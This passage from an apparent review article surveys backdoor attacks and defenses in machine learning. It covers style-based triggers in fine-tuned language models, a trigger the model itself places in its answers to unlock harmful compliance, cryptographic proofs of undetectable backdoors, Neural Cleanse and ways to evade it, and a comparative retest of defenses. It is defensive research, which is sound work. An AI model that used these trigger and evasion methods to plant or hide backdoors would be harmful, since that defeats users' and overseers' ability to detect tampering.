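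The researchers used a language model to rewrite ordinary sentences in six styles. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions, 20% of which were poisoned. They then tested the models on 200 customer support tickets of a kind they had not used in training.

| Style | Success rate across four models | Activation by ordinary tickets |
|---|---|---|
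| Bible | 97.0% to 100% | 1.0% to 2.5% |
| Shakespeare | 94.0% to 98.5% | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| Poetry | 93.5% to 100% | 3.0% to 17.0% |
| Informal | 81.5% to 92.0% | 2.0% to 9.5% |
| Step-by-step structure | 86.5% to 100% | 2.5% to 36.5% |
| Legal | 88.0% to 97.5% | 11.0% to 73.5% |

At the rates for the Bible style, which Wei and colleagues consider low, a company that handles 1,000 tickets a day would send the attacker's sentence in 10 to 25 replies to ordinary customers each day, and one complaint could be enough to start an investigation. The legal style would be useless as a trigger for some models, because they would add the sentence to most replies.

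An attacker who doesn't know where the model will operate cannot reliably predict how often ordinary inputs will activate the backdoor. In LLaMA-3.1, one of the four models, the backdoor triggered by legal style activated on 13.0% of ordinary general instructions but on 73.5% of ordinary tickets. Perhaps many customers already write to companies in a formal tone.

The researchers call their styles imperceptible, but some probably are not. Their example of the Bible style is a question about how to "portray the bond betwixt two or more entities" in a database. An automated system would process such a ticket normally, but an employee who read it would probably remember it. Informal and legal language would attract less attention, but ordinary customers also use it and could activate the backdoor by accident. The attacker faces much the same choice as with bandanas and custom-made objects.

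A more capable model may be better at telling the styles apart. The researchers also planted the behaviour in GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, through hidden instructions instead of training. None of the six styles activated it on ordinary tickets, and the success rates ranged from 59.5% to 91.5%. The experiment used only a data set of tickets, so it does not show whether employees would pass the sentence on or whether a company's other software would remove it.

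### Triggers in the model's own answers

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, tested an attack in which the user never types the trigger. The attacker first asks a harmless question that is likely to make the model use the trigger word in its answer. That answer stays in the conversation, which the model processes again before each reply. When the attacker then makes a harmful request, the trigger is already present and the model complies. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss the trigger, though it might still block the harmful request.

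The researchers chose "dormant" as the trigger, a word that fits questions about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology. A rarer word such as "petrichor" would appear by accident less often, but the attacker could hardly get the model to say it without asking suspicious questions. To estimate how often "dormant" would appear by accident, they counted the rounds of English conversation that contained it in three collections. It appeared in about one round in 5,000 in ChatAlpaca, one in 1,800 in UltraChat and one in 520 in WildChat.

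Most of these accidents would have no visible effect, because the backdoor matters only if the user then asks for something harmful. When a harmless question followed the trigger word, the backdoored models answered normally at least 97% of the time. An owner is therefore much less likely to discover this backdoor through ordinary use than one that inserts advertisements into replies to customers.

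The researchers fine-tuned four models on sets of 1,000 conversations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were poisoned. Once the word had appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of the harmful requests, but it appeared in only 22% to 65% of the conversations in the main test. With Gemma and a 5% poisoning rate, for instance, the word appeared in 22% of conversations and the model then complied with 100% of the harmful requests, so an attacker using those questions would have succeeded about 22% of the time.

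That figure probably understates what an attacker could do. The researchers deliberately chose questions that often failed to produce the word, so that they could also test how the models behaved without it, and they report that better questions produced it almost every time. An attacker can also see whether the word is in the answer and ask something else if it isn't, while a person in front of a camera gets no such feedback.

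In the control tests, the same Gemma model still complied with about 17% of the harmful requests when the first question failed to produce the word, although it refused 99% of them after an ordinary conversation. A developer who tested refusals only after unrelated questions would have missed this weakness. The researchers tested only conversations with two questions, so they don't know whether the word would still work after many intervening messages. The attack also cannot work where a service treats every question separately, because the model then never sees its earlier answer.

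## Proofs about whether a backdoor can be found or removed

When a defense misses a backdoor in an experiment, a better defense might still have found it, so some researchers have tried to prove what any defense can or cannot do. Most of their proofs concern efficient methods, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Many also rely on the kind of assumption that ordinary encryption depends on, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

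### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants. Whether the bank can discover the backdoor depends on whether it can see the model's weights or can only submit applications and read the decisions.

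The researchers proved that the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only submit applications. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which software makers use to prove that an update is theirs. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly create one. The backdoored model gives the attacker's answer only when the input contains a valid signature. The bank could test billions of applications and never produce one, because it doesn't have the key.

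Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so the model's clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. Examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone without the key make new ones, so a bank that caught one fraudulent application could not use it to work out the next.

A bank that can see the weights might notice a signature check in the model, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights, but only for two kinds of network. Both have a single layer between input and output, which the developer fills with random numbers instead of training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but uses numbers that only look random. No efficient test can tell the difference, even with the weights and the training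 data. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature check, because anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

The researchers also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by the standard method does not change it. Fine-tuning would then never remove the backdoor, but a user who tried to adapt the model to a new task would soon notice that it learned nothing.

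### Extending the proof to deeper networks

The proof for visible weights does not easily extend to the models people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the proof compares the backdoored weights with random numbers of a known distribution, and the weights of a pretrained model have no known distribution. Second, in a network with many layers, a change to one layer also affects the later ones. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that its code reveals less about how it works. In theory it could hide a backdoor in any network, including a language model, but it is far too inefficient to use.

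Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the proof to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers and turn the input into a much shorter list. The remaining layers must roughly preserve the distances between these lists, so that similar lists lead to similar outputs and different lists to different outputs. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. For these networks, even a tester with the weights and unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether there is a backdoor.

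Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, theirs lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which could cause a false match in a recognition system. Nobody else can efficiently find such pairs. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the key to one of the 2022 constructions for visible weights gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

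Most image classifiers and language models train their first layer too, so they don't meet the first condition. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to apply the cryptographic approach to modern image classifiers, including transformers, the design behind most language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence that this backdoor withstands defenses applied after training is experimental. Other defenses might still find or remove it.

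### When a trigger is just another feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe a non-cryptographic obstacle to finding backdoors. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. The hat was a trigger, but a dataset that nobody had tampered with might also contain cats in hats.

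Suppose two people each contribute the same 1,000 animal pictures to a model's training data, and 20 of the pictures show cats in hats. One person found the 20 on a website for dressed-up pets. The other chose them so that the model would mistake anything in a hat for a cat. Because the files are identical, a program that examines only the files must give the same result for both people. It will either flag an honest contributor or miss an attack, however much computing power it has.

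An attacker may not need to contribute any training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ordinary ImageNet data label the picture "tennis ball". This is a natural trojan, since nobody planted it.

They conclude that every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack. The sunglasses and bandanas in Wenger and colleagues' tests happened to violate the assumptions of Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse, and an adaptive attacker can violate such assumptions on purpose.

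Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more example with that feature to the training set changes a model's performance on such examples. A successful backdoor needs a strong trigger because a few examples have to change the model's behaviour a lot. If some ordinary feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

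With this assumption, they proved that a particular search finds exactly the poisoned examples. The proof also assumes that a model's output can be predicted accurately by adding up a separate contribution from each training example. The exact search would take too long, so they used an approximation without the same guarantee.

The researchers tested the defense on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Without a defense, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with a trigger. After the researchers removed the suspicious examples and retrained the models, that share rose to 83% to 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points. An earlier defense called ISPL, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks but much worse against one.

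In one experiment, the strongest-feature assumption failed because there was too much poison. Half of the poisoned examples were enough to produce the full effect, so adding more made no difference, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. The researchers solved this by using smaller samples of the data for the measurement. They also had to train 100,000 small models for each experiment, which would be infeasible with large models.

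### Detecting a trigger by learning

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which a defender checks individual inputs while the model is running. The attacker starts with a clean model that answers yes or no. An input is then drawn at random as the trigger, and the attacker alters the model to change its answer to the trigger while changing its answers to at most a tiny share of all inputs. The defender gets either the clean model and a random input, or the backdoored model and the trigger, and has to say which.

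The result requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing the clean model, they could start with a clean model that already treats the trigger specially, then backdoor it by making it treat some other input specially instead. Whether the model was clean or backdoored, the defender would see a model with one special input and be asked about a different input, so they could only guess. Real attackers choose their own triggers, which limits how far the result applies.

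A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if the share of changed inputs is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of yes and no answers.

The defender collects the suspect model's answers to random inputs, uses them to predict its answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. They repeat this with new random inputs and take a majority vote. Suppose d, which measures the model's flexibility, is 100, and the backdoor changes the model's answer to one input in a million. The defender can then use about 200,000 inputs each time, with at most a one in five chance that the backdoor affects any of them. By the proof's bound, with enough repetitions the defender's chance of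 winning is at least 1 − 3 × 100 / 200,000, or 99.85%. A large neural network is far more flexible. If d were a billion, the guarantee would hold only for backdoors that change the answers to far fewer than one input in a billion.

This general method would take too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from random labelled examples. They also proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all logic circuits of manageable size, because an attacker can obfuscate the circuit. A defender who knew how the circuit was made could easily find the trigger, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such obfuscation.

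A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor without learning anything. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a particular answer that lies 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few inputs has to use a deep answer, so the defender can flag inputs that take too many questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, flagging every input that takes 20 or more questions would wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of clean inputs. But real inputs are rarely all equally likely, and deployed neural networks are not small decision trees.

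### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the defender knows how much the attacker can change an input. An attacker who controls the model can also corrupt its answers for every input near the chosen one.

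*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by querying the model on inputs that may be far away. The paper explains the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the program works with remainders after division by 100, and a user wants 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 62, and asks for 37 + 62, which is 99, and for 45 − 62, which is 83. The user then asks for 99 + 83, which is 82, the correct answer. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs were corrupted.

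The attacker chooses where a machine learning model makes errors, so the defender needs a more careful method. Suppose house prices follow a linear formula, rising or falling in a straight line as a house's measurements change. To estimate the price of one house, the defender picks two random points on a line through that house's measurements, gets the model's price for each, and extends the straight line through those prices to the house in question. They repeat this many times and take the median. Each point on its own is an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't corrupt the answers to many of them without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can measure.

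The model can have been tampered with in any way as long as it is accurate on average, and the defender does not need to see its weights. The conditions on the task are much stricter. The inputs must be spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents, and the true answers must nearly follow a linear formula or, in another version, a polynomial. In the basic linear version, errors grow with the number of measurements. To guarantee a price within $1,000 from 100 measurements, nearly all true prices would have to fit the formula to within 50 cents, and the model would have to match those prices just as closely.

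*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives another method, which produces a complete clean model. It works for tasks with evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs whose true answers depend on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. For some of these tasks, it is faster than training a new model from scratch, which a defender with enough data could always do instead. The paper presents these results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for real systems, though nobody knows a simple formula for real tasks such as deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign.

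### Attackers who can only poison data

The impossibility proofs assume an attacker who trains the model, or at least supplies the random numbers used in training. Someone who adds 250 documents to a public data set controls neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that an attacker who acts only through the labels of training examples cannot keep the trigger secret the way a signature key is kept secret.

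A trigger can be a general rule, such as a writing style, that covers unlimited inputs. Suppose an attacker plants such a rule by training a model on 10,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without. If the attack works, the model has learned to tell the two kinds apart. A defender with 10,000 similar examples, each correctly labeled as having the trigger or not, could run the same training and learn the same rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker cannot plant it through training either.

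Experiments on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave the expected results. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule. The attacker and the defender also scored similarly on three published attacks on language models, which use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers.

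The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, a requirement Yao considered unrealistic. The paper suggests getting them by provoking the model or investigating a past attack. In one test, a trigger-inversion method found suitable examples for triggers made of up to eight separate strings. However, the method searched for inputs that produced the attacker's chosen response, which a real defender may not know. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the text of the poisoned examples to a secret key. Someone who writes whole documents could try this, although no known poisoning attack does so to make its trigger cryptographically secure.

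### Which proofs apply to which systems

| Work | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Where the result holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | The finished model | Queries | Any classifier | No efficient test finds the backdoor |
| The same | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | No efficient test finds the backdoor |
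| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Weights | Deep networks that meet three conditions | No test finds the backdoor reliably |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Some of the training data | Training data | Data in which the trigger is the strongest feature | An exact search finds the poisoned examples |
| Christiano and colleagues | The model, but not the choice of trigger | Weights and a suspicious input | Classes of models that are efficient to learn | An efficient test recognises the trigger |
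| *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* | The whole model | Queries, and in some versions labelled data | Tasks whose true answers nearly follow a simple rule | The defender makes the backdoor harmless |
| *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* | Labels of training examples | Weights and examples with the trigger | Any backdoor planted this way | The defender can learn the trigger rule |

The impossibility result for queries matters most to customers of closed commercial services, who cannot see the weights. Customers who don't trust the provider cannot rule out a backdoor through any amount of testing. The theorem does not show that any provider has planted one, or that a less sophisticated backdoor would be equally hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

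Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can examine its weights. No practical method of planting a backdoor in such a model has been proven to evade every efficient test, but nobody has proven that a defender could find or remove the backdoor either. The existing proofs that detection or removal is possible either assume the defender has the trigger, which the user doesn't, or apply to much simpler models and tasks.

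A customer who specifies the training procedure can also require the trainer to prove that they followed it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the customer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or check where they came from. Producing such a proof currently takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Such a proof also doesn't help a customer who pays for the trainer's expertise, because the trainer then chooses the procedure.

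## Published defenses retested under common conditions

The proofs cover few deployed networks, so anyone choosing a defense has to rely mostly on experiments. The inventors of a defense usually run these experiments and choose the data sets, attacks and settings. Other researchers can test many defenses under the same conditions to find out how much a good result depends on those choices.

Neural Cleanse, a defense for defenders who have only clean examples, was first published in 2019 and was a standard baseline for new defenses by 2020. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) still tested its attack against Neural Cleanse.

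### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Making a clean model mistake every traffic sign for a speed limit sign would require changing a large part of each picture. In a backdoored model, it is enough to add the trigger, which attackers usually keep small so that nobody notices it. Neural Cleanse therefore takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to clean images of all other kinds.

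The program describes a change with a mask m and a pattern Δ. The pattern contains a colour for every pixel. The mask contains a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how far the pattern covers the original image x. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a label y, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

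loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered image, and the loss is low when the model gives that image the label y. |m| is the sum of all the numbers in the mask, so it roughly counts the pixels that the pattern replaces. The weight λ determines how strongly the search favours small masks. Yao adjusted it during the search so that the final pattern sent more than 99% of clean images to the label.

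The program has one mask size for each label and checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose a model has ten labels, and their masks cover 16, 62, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86, 90, 98 and 104 pixels. The median is 80. The sorted distances from the median are 2, 2, 6, 6, 10, 10, 18, 18, 24 and 64. The median of these distances is 10. It is called the median absolute deviation, and it measures spread in a way that a few extreme values hardly affect. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, and gives 14.8. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number, which is 64 / 14.8 = 4.3 for the first label and 18 / 14.8 = 1.2 for the second. Neural Cleanse flags labels that have small masks and an index above 2, so it flags only the first label.

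The threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution, in which about 5% of values lie that far from the middle. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) wrongly concludes from this that any model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If the mask sizes for ten clean labels were independent and normally distributed, about a fifth of clean models would have at least one mask small enough to be flagged. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on what share of the screened models have one.

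### Removing what the search finds

Yao tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. Four recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models from the inventors of Trojan Attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2, though there were only five clean models because the two Trojan Attack models share one. Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a backdoored model with 1,283 labels, and one label in another backdoored model.

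The search may find a pattern that differs from the attacker's trigger. For digits, it found a 12-pixel pattern in the same corner as the real 16-pixel trigger. For one of the Trojan Attack models, it found a pattern of about 311 pixels in a different part of the image from the real 3,481-pixel trigger. Both patterns activated the backdoor reliably. A defender can therefore use a reconstructed pattern even if it doesn't match the real trigger, but how well this works depends on how the defender uses it.

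One option is a run-time filter. The defender finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the reconstructed pattern, and rejects inputs that activate them strongly. When set to reject 5% of clean inputs, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered inputs in the four ordinary models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the Trojan Attack models.

A defender can also prune the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed pattern. In the traffic sign model, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. In one of the Trojan Attack models, the same treatment cut the reconstructed pattern's success rate to 10.1% but left the real trigger's at 87.3%. A defender can measure only the reconstructed pattern's success rate and would have thought the repair had worked.

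Unlearning gave the best results. The defender adds the reconstructed pattern to some clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them, so it learns to ignore the pattern. Yao compared unlearning with further training on clean images alone.

| Model | Attack success rate before | After unlearning | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
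| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, for traffic signs. However, Yao used a tenth of the original training data for unlearning, or all of it for the model with 65 people. A tenth of the larger face data set is more than 37,000 images, far more than the small set of clean examples the defense is supposed to need. Yao reports that the amount made little difference, but someone who downloads a model would have to use similar images instead of the original training data.

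### Time, large triggers and partial backdoors

The program has to repeat its search for every label. For the model that recognizes 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, so the inspection took 5.2 hours. Inspecting models that recognize 2,622 people could take up to 17 days, because there were more labels and each search was slower. Yao found that the labels with the smallest masks usually stood out after about ten steps of the search. Running the full search only for the 100 most suspicious labels, and for 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes, reduced the inspection from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the right label.

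An attacker can try to evade detection by using a bigger trigger. In the invented example, the flagged mask would evade detection if it covered more than about 50 pixels. In Yao's traffic sign model, a white square did so once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the model with 1,283 people. A clean model with more labels usually needs larger changes before it confuses them all, so a large trigger is still small by comparison.

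The attacker can instead plant backdoors for many labels, so that a small mask is no longer unusual. If five of the ten masks in the example covered 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 pixels and the other five stayed at 82 or more, the smallest would have an anomaly index of only 0.7. In Yao's tests, the method could detect backdoors when up to 3 of 10 digits, 8 of 43 traffic signs or 375 of 1,283 people had one. Beyond these limits, the outlier test failed, but the search still found working patterns for the poisoned labels. A cautious defender could therefore train the model to unlearn the pattern for every label. When Yao did this with traffic signs, the attack's average success rate fell to 2.8%, even though every label had a backdoor.

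Several triggers for the same label were less of a problem. One round of search and unlearning removed only one of nine triggers, but three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

A partial backdoor is harder to find because no small pattern works on every image. For example, it might make a model label stop signs as speed limit signs but not affect any other signs. The defender has to search each pair of original and target labels separately. Yao did this successfully for digits, which have 90 pairs. A model that recognizes 1,283 people has about 1.6 million pairs, and at 14.6 seconds each, the search would take nine months on the same processor.

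### What other researchers found with Neural Cleanse

Clean models can have small masks too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, and the model classified it as one. Such natural trojans are much older than backdoor research. Yao retells Marvin Minsky's story of an early network that seemed to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. It had only learned to look at the bottom right corner of the page, where one group had whole notes and the other usually had quarter notes. A detector that looks for shortcuts should flag this network, and its owner would want to know about the shortcut even though nobody had attacked the network.

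*Pick your Poison* points out that the search can also stop at a poor solution and miss the kind of patch trigger it was meant to find. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), two backdoored CIFAR-10 models had maximum anomaly indices of 0.81 and 1.65, while a clean model had 1.32, so no threshold could have separated the clean model from both backdoored ones.

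*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) presents a backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantizes the model. Neural Cleanse classified the full-precision models as clean in the cases where it gave stable results. After quantization, its anomaly index was above 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor, for four combinations of data set and architecture. The paper also describes Neural Cleanse as unstable when the trigger's size, shape or pattern varies.

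Neural Cleanse also missed latent backdoors, most physical triggers and the dormant backdoors of *BadBone*. These results are hard to combine because each group of researchers used its own models and sometimes its own version of Neural Cleanse. The version in *Poison-then-Hide*, for example, runs for at most 300 steps per label and has an extra term that favours smooth masks.

### How researchers test their defenses

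Abad and colleagues collected 183 defense papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security, and recorded how each defense had been evaluated. They found heavy use of small images, and most papers used about three data sets and one to five attacks. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, and the triggers were usually visible. Only 9 papers reported how well the attack was hidden.

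Many papers also leave out information an operator would need. About 5% report how long the defense takes to run. About 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report clean accuracy, while about 65% and 80%, respectively, report the attack success rate. A defense can reduce the attack success rate to zero by ruining the model, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that the defense works. Around 80% of the papers provide source code, which made it possible to rerun some of the defenses.

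### Testing 16 defenses on the same attacks

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. Three of the four architectures were conventional image networks, and the fourth was a vision transformer, which applies the design behind most language models to images. The paper lists 16 defenses, though it gives the number as 15 in some places.

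The retest used five attacks. BadNets stamps a small patch on the image, Blended lays a faint picture over it, and WaNet warps it slightly. AdvDoor adds a computed pattern that models are already sensitive to. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, which means the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The researchers poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the training data, and also ran each defense on unpoisoned data. They had to use lower rates for Narcissus because a clean-label attack can only poison images of the target class, and each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100.

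The researchers ran every defense at the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably made several defenses perform worse than they could. But an operator who doesn't have the trigger could hardly tune them.

The following table shows results for seven of the defenses at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and architectures. The first row, calculated from the paper's figures, gives averages without a defense over all poisoning rates. For ImageNet-1K, it includes only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, because the other two attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defense.

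| Defense | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | Failed | Failed |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
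| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. It tries to pick out a clean part of the training data before training begins. The model's average accuracy was about 71% at every poisoning rate, the same as without a defense, and the attack success rate stayed below 1.5%. Metasift also worked on all four architectures.

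Metasift failed on CIFAR-100, which has fewer classes and smaller images. Accuracy was about 12%, and at a poisoning rate of 20% the attacks succeeded 68.3% of the time. An operator who had tested Metasift only on CIFAR-100 would have rejected the one method that worked on the harder data set. Perhaps a defense that trains on selected examples works less well when there are few images to select from. Metasift also needs the training data, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished model.

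NAD and PDB did best on the two easier data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-100. NAD retrains a copy of the model to correct the original, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor during training to counter the attacker's. On MNIST, PDB kept accuracy at about 99% and brought the attack success rate below 10%. On CIFAR-100, both reduced the success rate to 1% or less against simple added triggers. On ImageNet-1K, PDB failed completely and NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

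The 50% attack success rate after NAD on ImageNet-1K is probably meaningless, because the rate was also 50% when nobody had poisoned the data. If a ruined model gives every image the same label, the attack success rate is 100% when that label happens to be the attacker's and 0% otherwise. The 0.9% rate after I-BAU, which tries to make a model unlearn possible triggers, is misleadingly low because the model classified only 2.1% of ordinary images correctly.

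BadExpert, which filters inputs while the model runs, preserved accuracy but let through most images containing the trigger. Spectral Signatures removed most of the model's accuracy on ImageNet-1K and did not stop the attacks either.

A defense that works against difficult attacks may still fail against easy ones. A method that clusters training examples by whether they help each other's classification let BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks, succeed 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100. Narcissus was harder for most defenses to stop, but Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace, held the attack's success rate to about 22%, with accuracy at about 53%. On CIFAR-100, attacks against this defense succeeded about 7% of the time with one conventional network and about 51% of the time with the vision transformer.

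Abad and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on ten poisoned models, using only MNIST and CIFAR-100. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks. These results agree with Yao's for small visible squares and suggest that Neural Cleanse's success was not due only to its inventors' settings. They do not show how well the method would work on a large data set or against an attacker who keeps the labels correct.

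Some averages in the table hide a lot of variation. Without a defense, WaNet succeeded only 34% to 48% of the time on CIFAR-100, so a defense can appear to have halved the usual attack success rate when the attack was weak from the start. The researchers repeated one experiment ten times, and for more than half of the defenses the attack success rate varied widely from run to run. A difference of a few percentage points between two defenses may therefore be due to chance.

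### What defenses cost when there is no attack

Most operators who run a defense will have a clean model, so they lose accuracy without getting any benefit. In tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, models trained on clean data averaged 79.9% accuracy with no defense, 71.6% with PDB, 68.3% with NAD and 55.3% with Trap and Replace. NAD therefore raised the number of mistakes from about 20 to about 32 per 100 images. Few companies would accept that many more mistakes to protect against an attack they have never seen. These averages may leave out configurations in which a defense failed, so the real losses could be larger.

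ABL, which trains the model to resist suspicious examples, did not reduce accuracy on clean data, where it stayed at 79.9%. But accuracy fell to 64.0% when 1% of the data was poisoned, and to 17.9% when 20% was. A trial on clean data would not have revealed the loss.

A defense's measured effect on accuracy depends on which model it is compared with. Yao's unlearning raised the accuracy of one Trojan Attack model from 70.8% to 79.2%, but the model was 77.2% accurate before it was backdoored, so most of the gain only repaired the attack's damage. In *BadBone*, the attacker's training had made the model more accurate, so a defense that removed this advantage looked harmful. *TARE* (2026) proposes evaluating a twin model that was never poisoned before judging a defense's effects. A single clean twin can still be a poor baseline if its training run went badly. In the experiments of Abad and colleagues,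 one of the four networks, ResNet-18, was 57.7% accurate on ImageNet-1K without an attack but about 64% to 65% accurate under each of five attacks, and it is unlikely that all five improved it.

The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time in total, or about an hour and a half each, not counting Neural Cleanse, Unicorn (another trigger-inversion method) or the runs that timed out. PDB and two other defenses did not finish within ten hours in some tests, and some runs on ImageNet-1K failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Some defenses took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, probably because they kept searching for a backdoor that wasn't there.

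The computing time required also limits who can check published results. The study, including preparation and failed attempts, used up a year's allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. It covered fewer than a tenth of the 183 defenses, all of them for images.

### Attackers who know the defense

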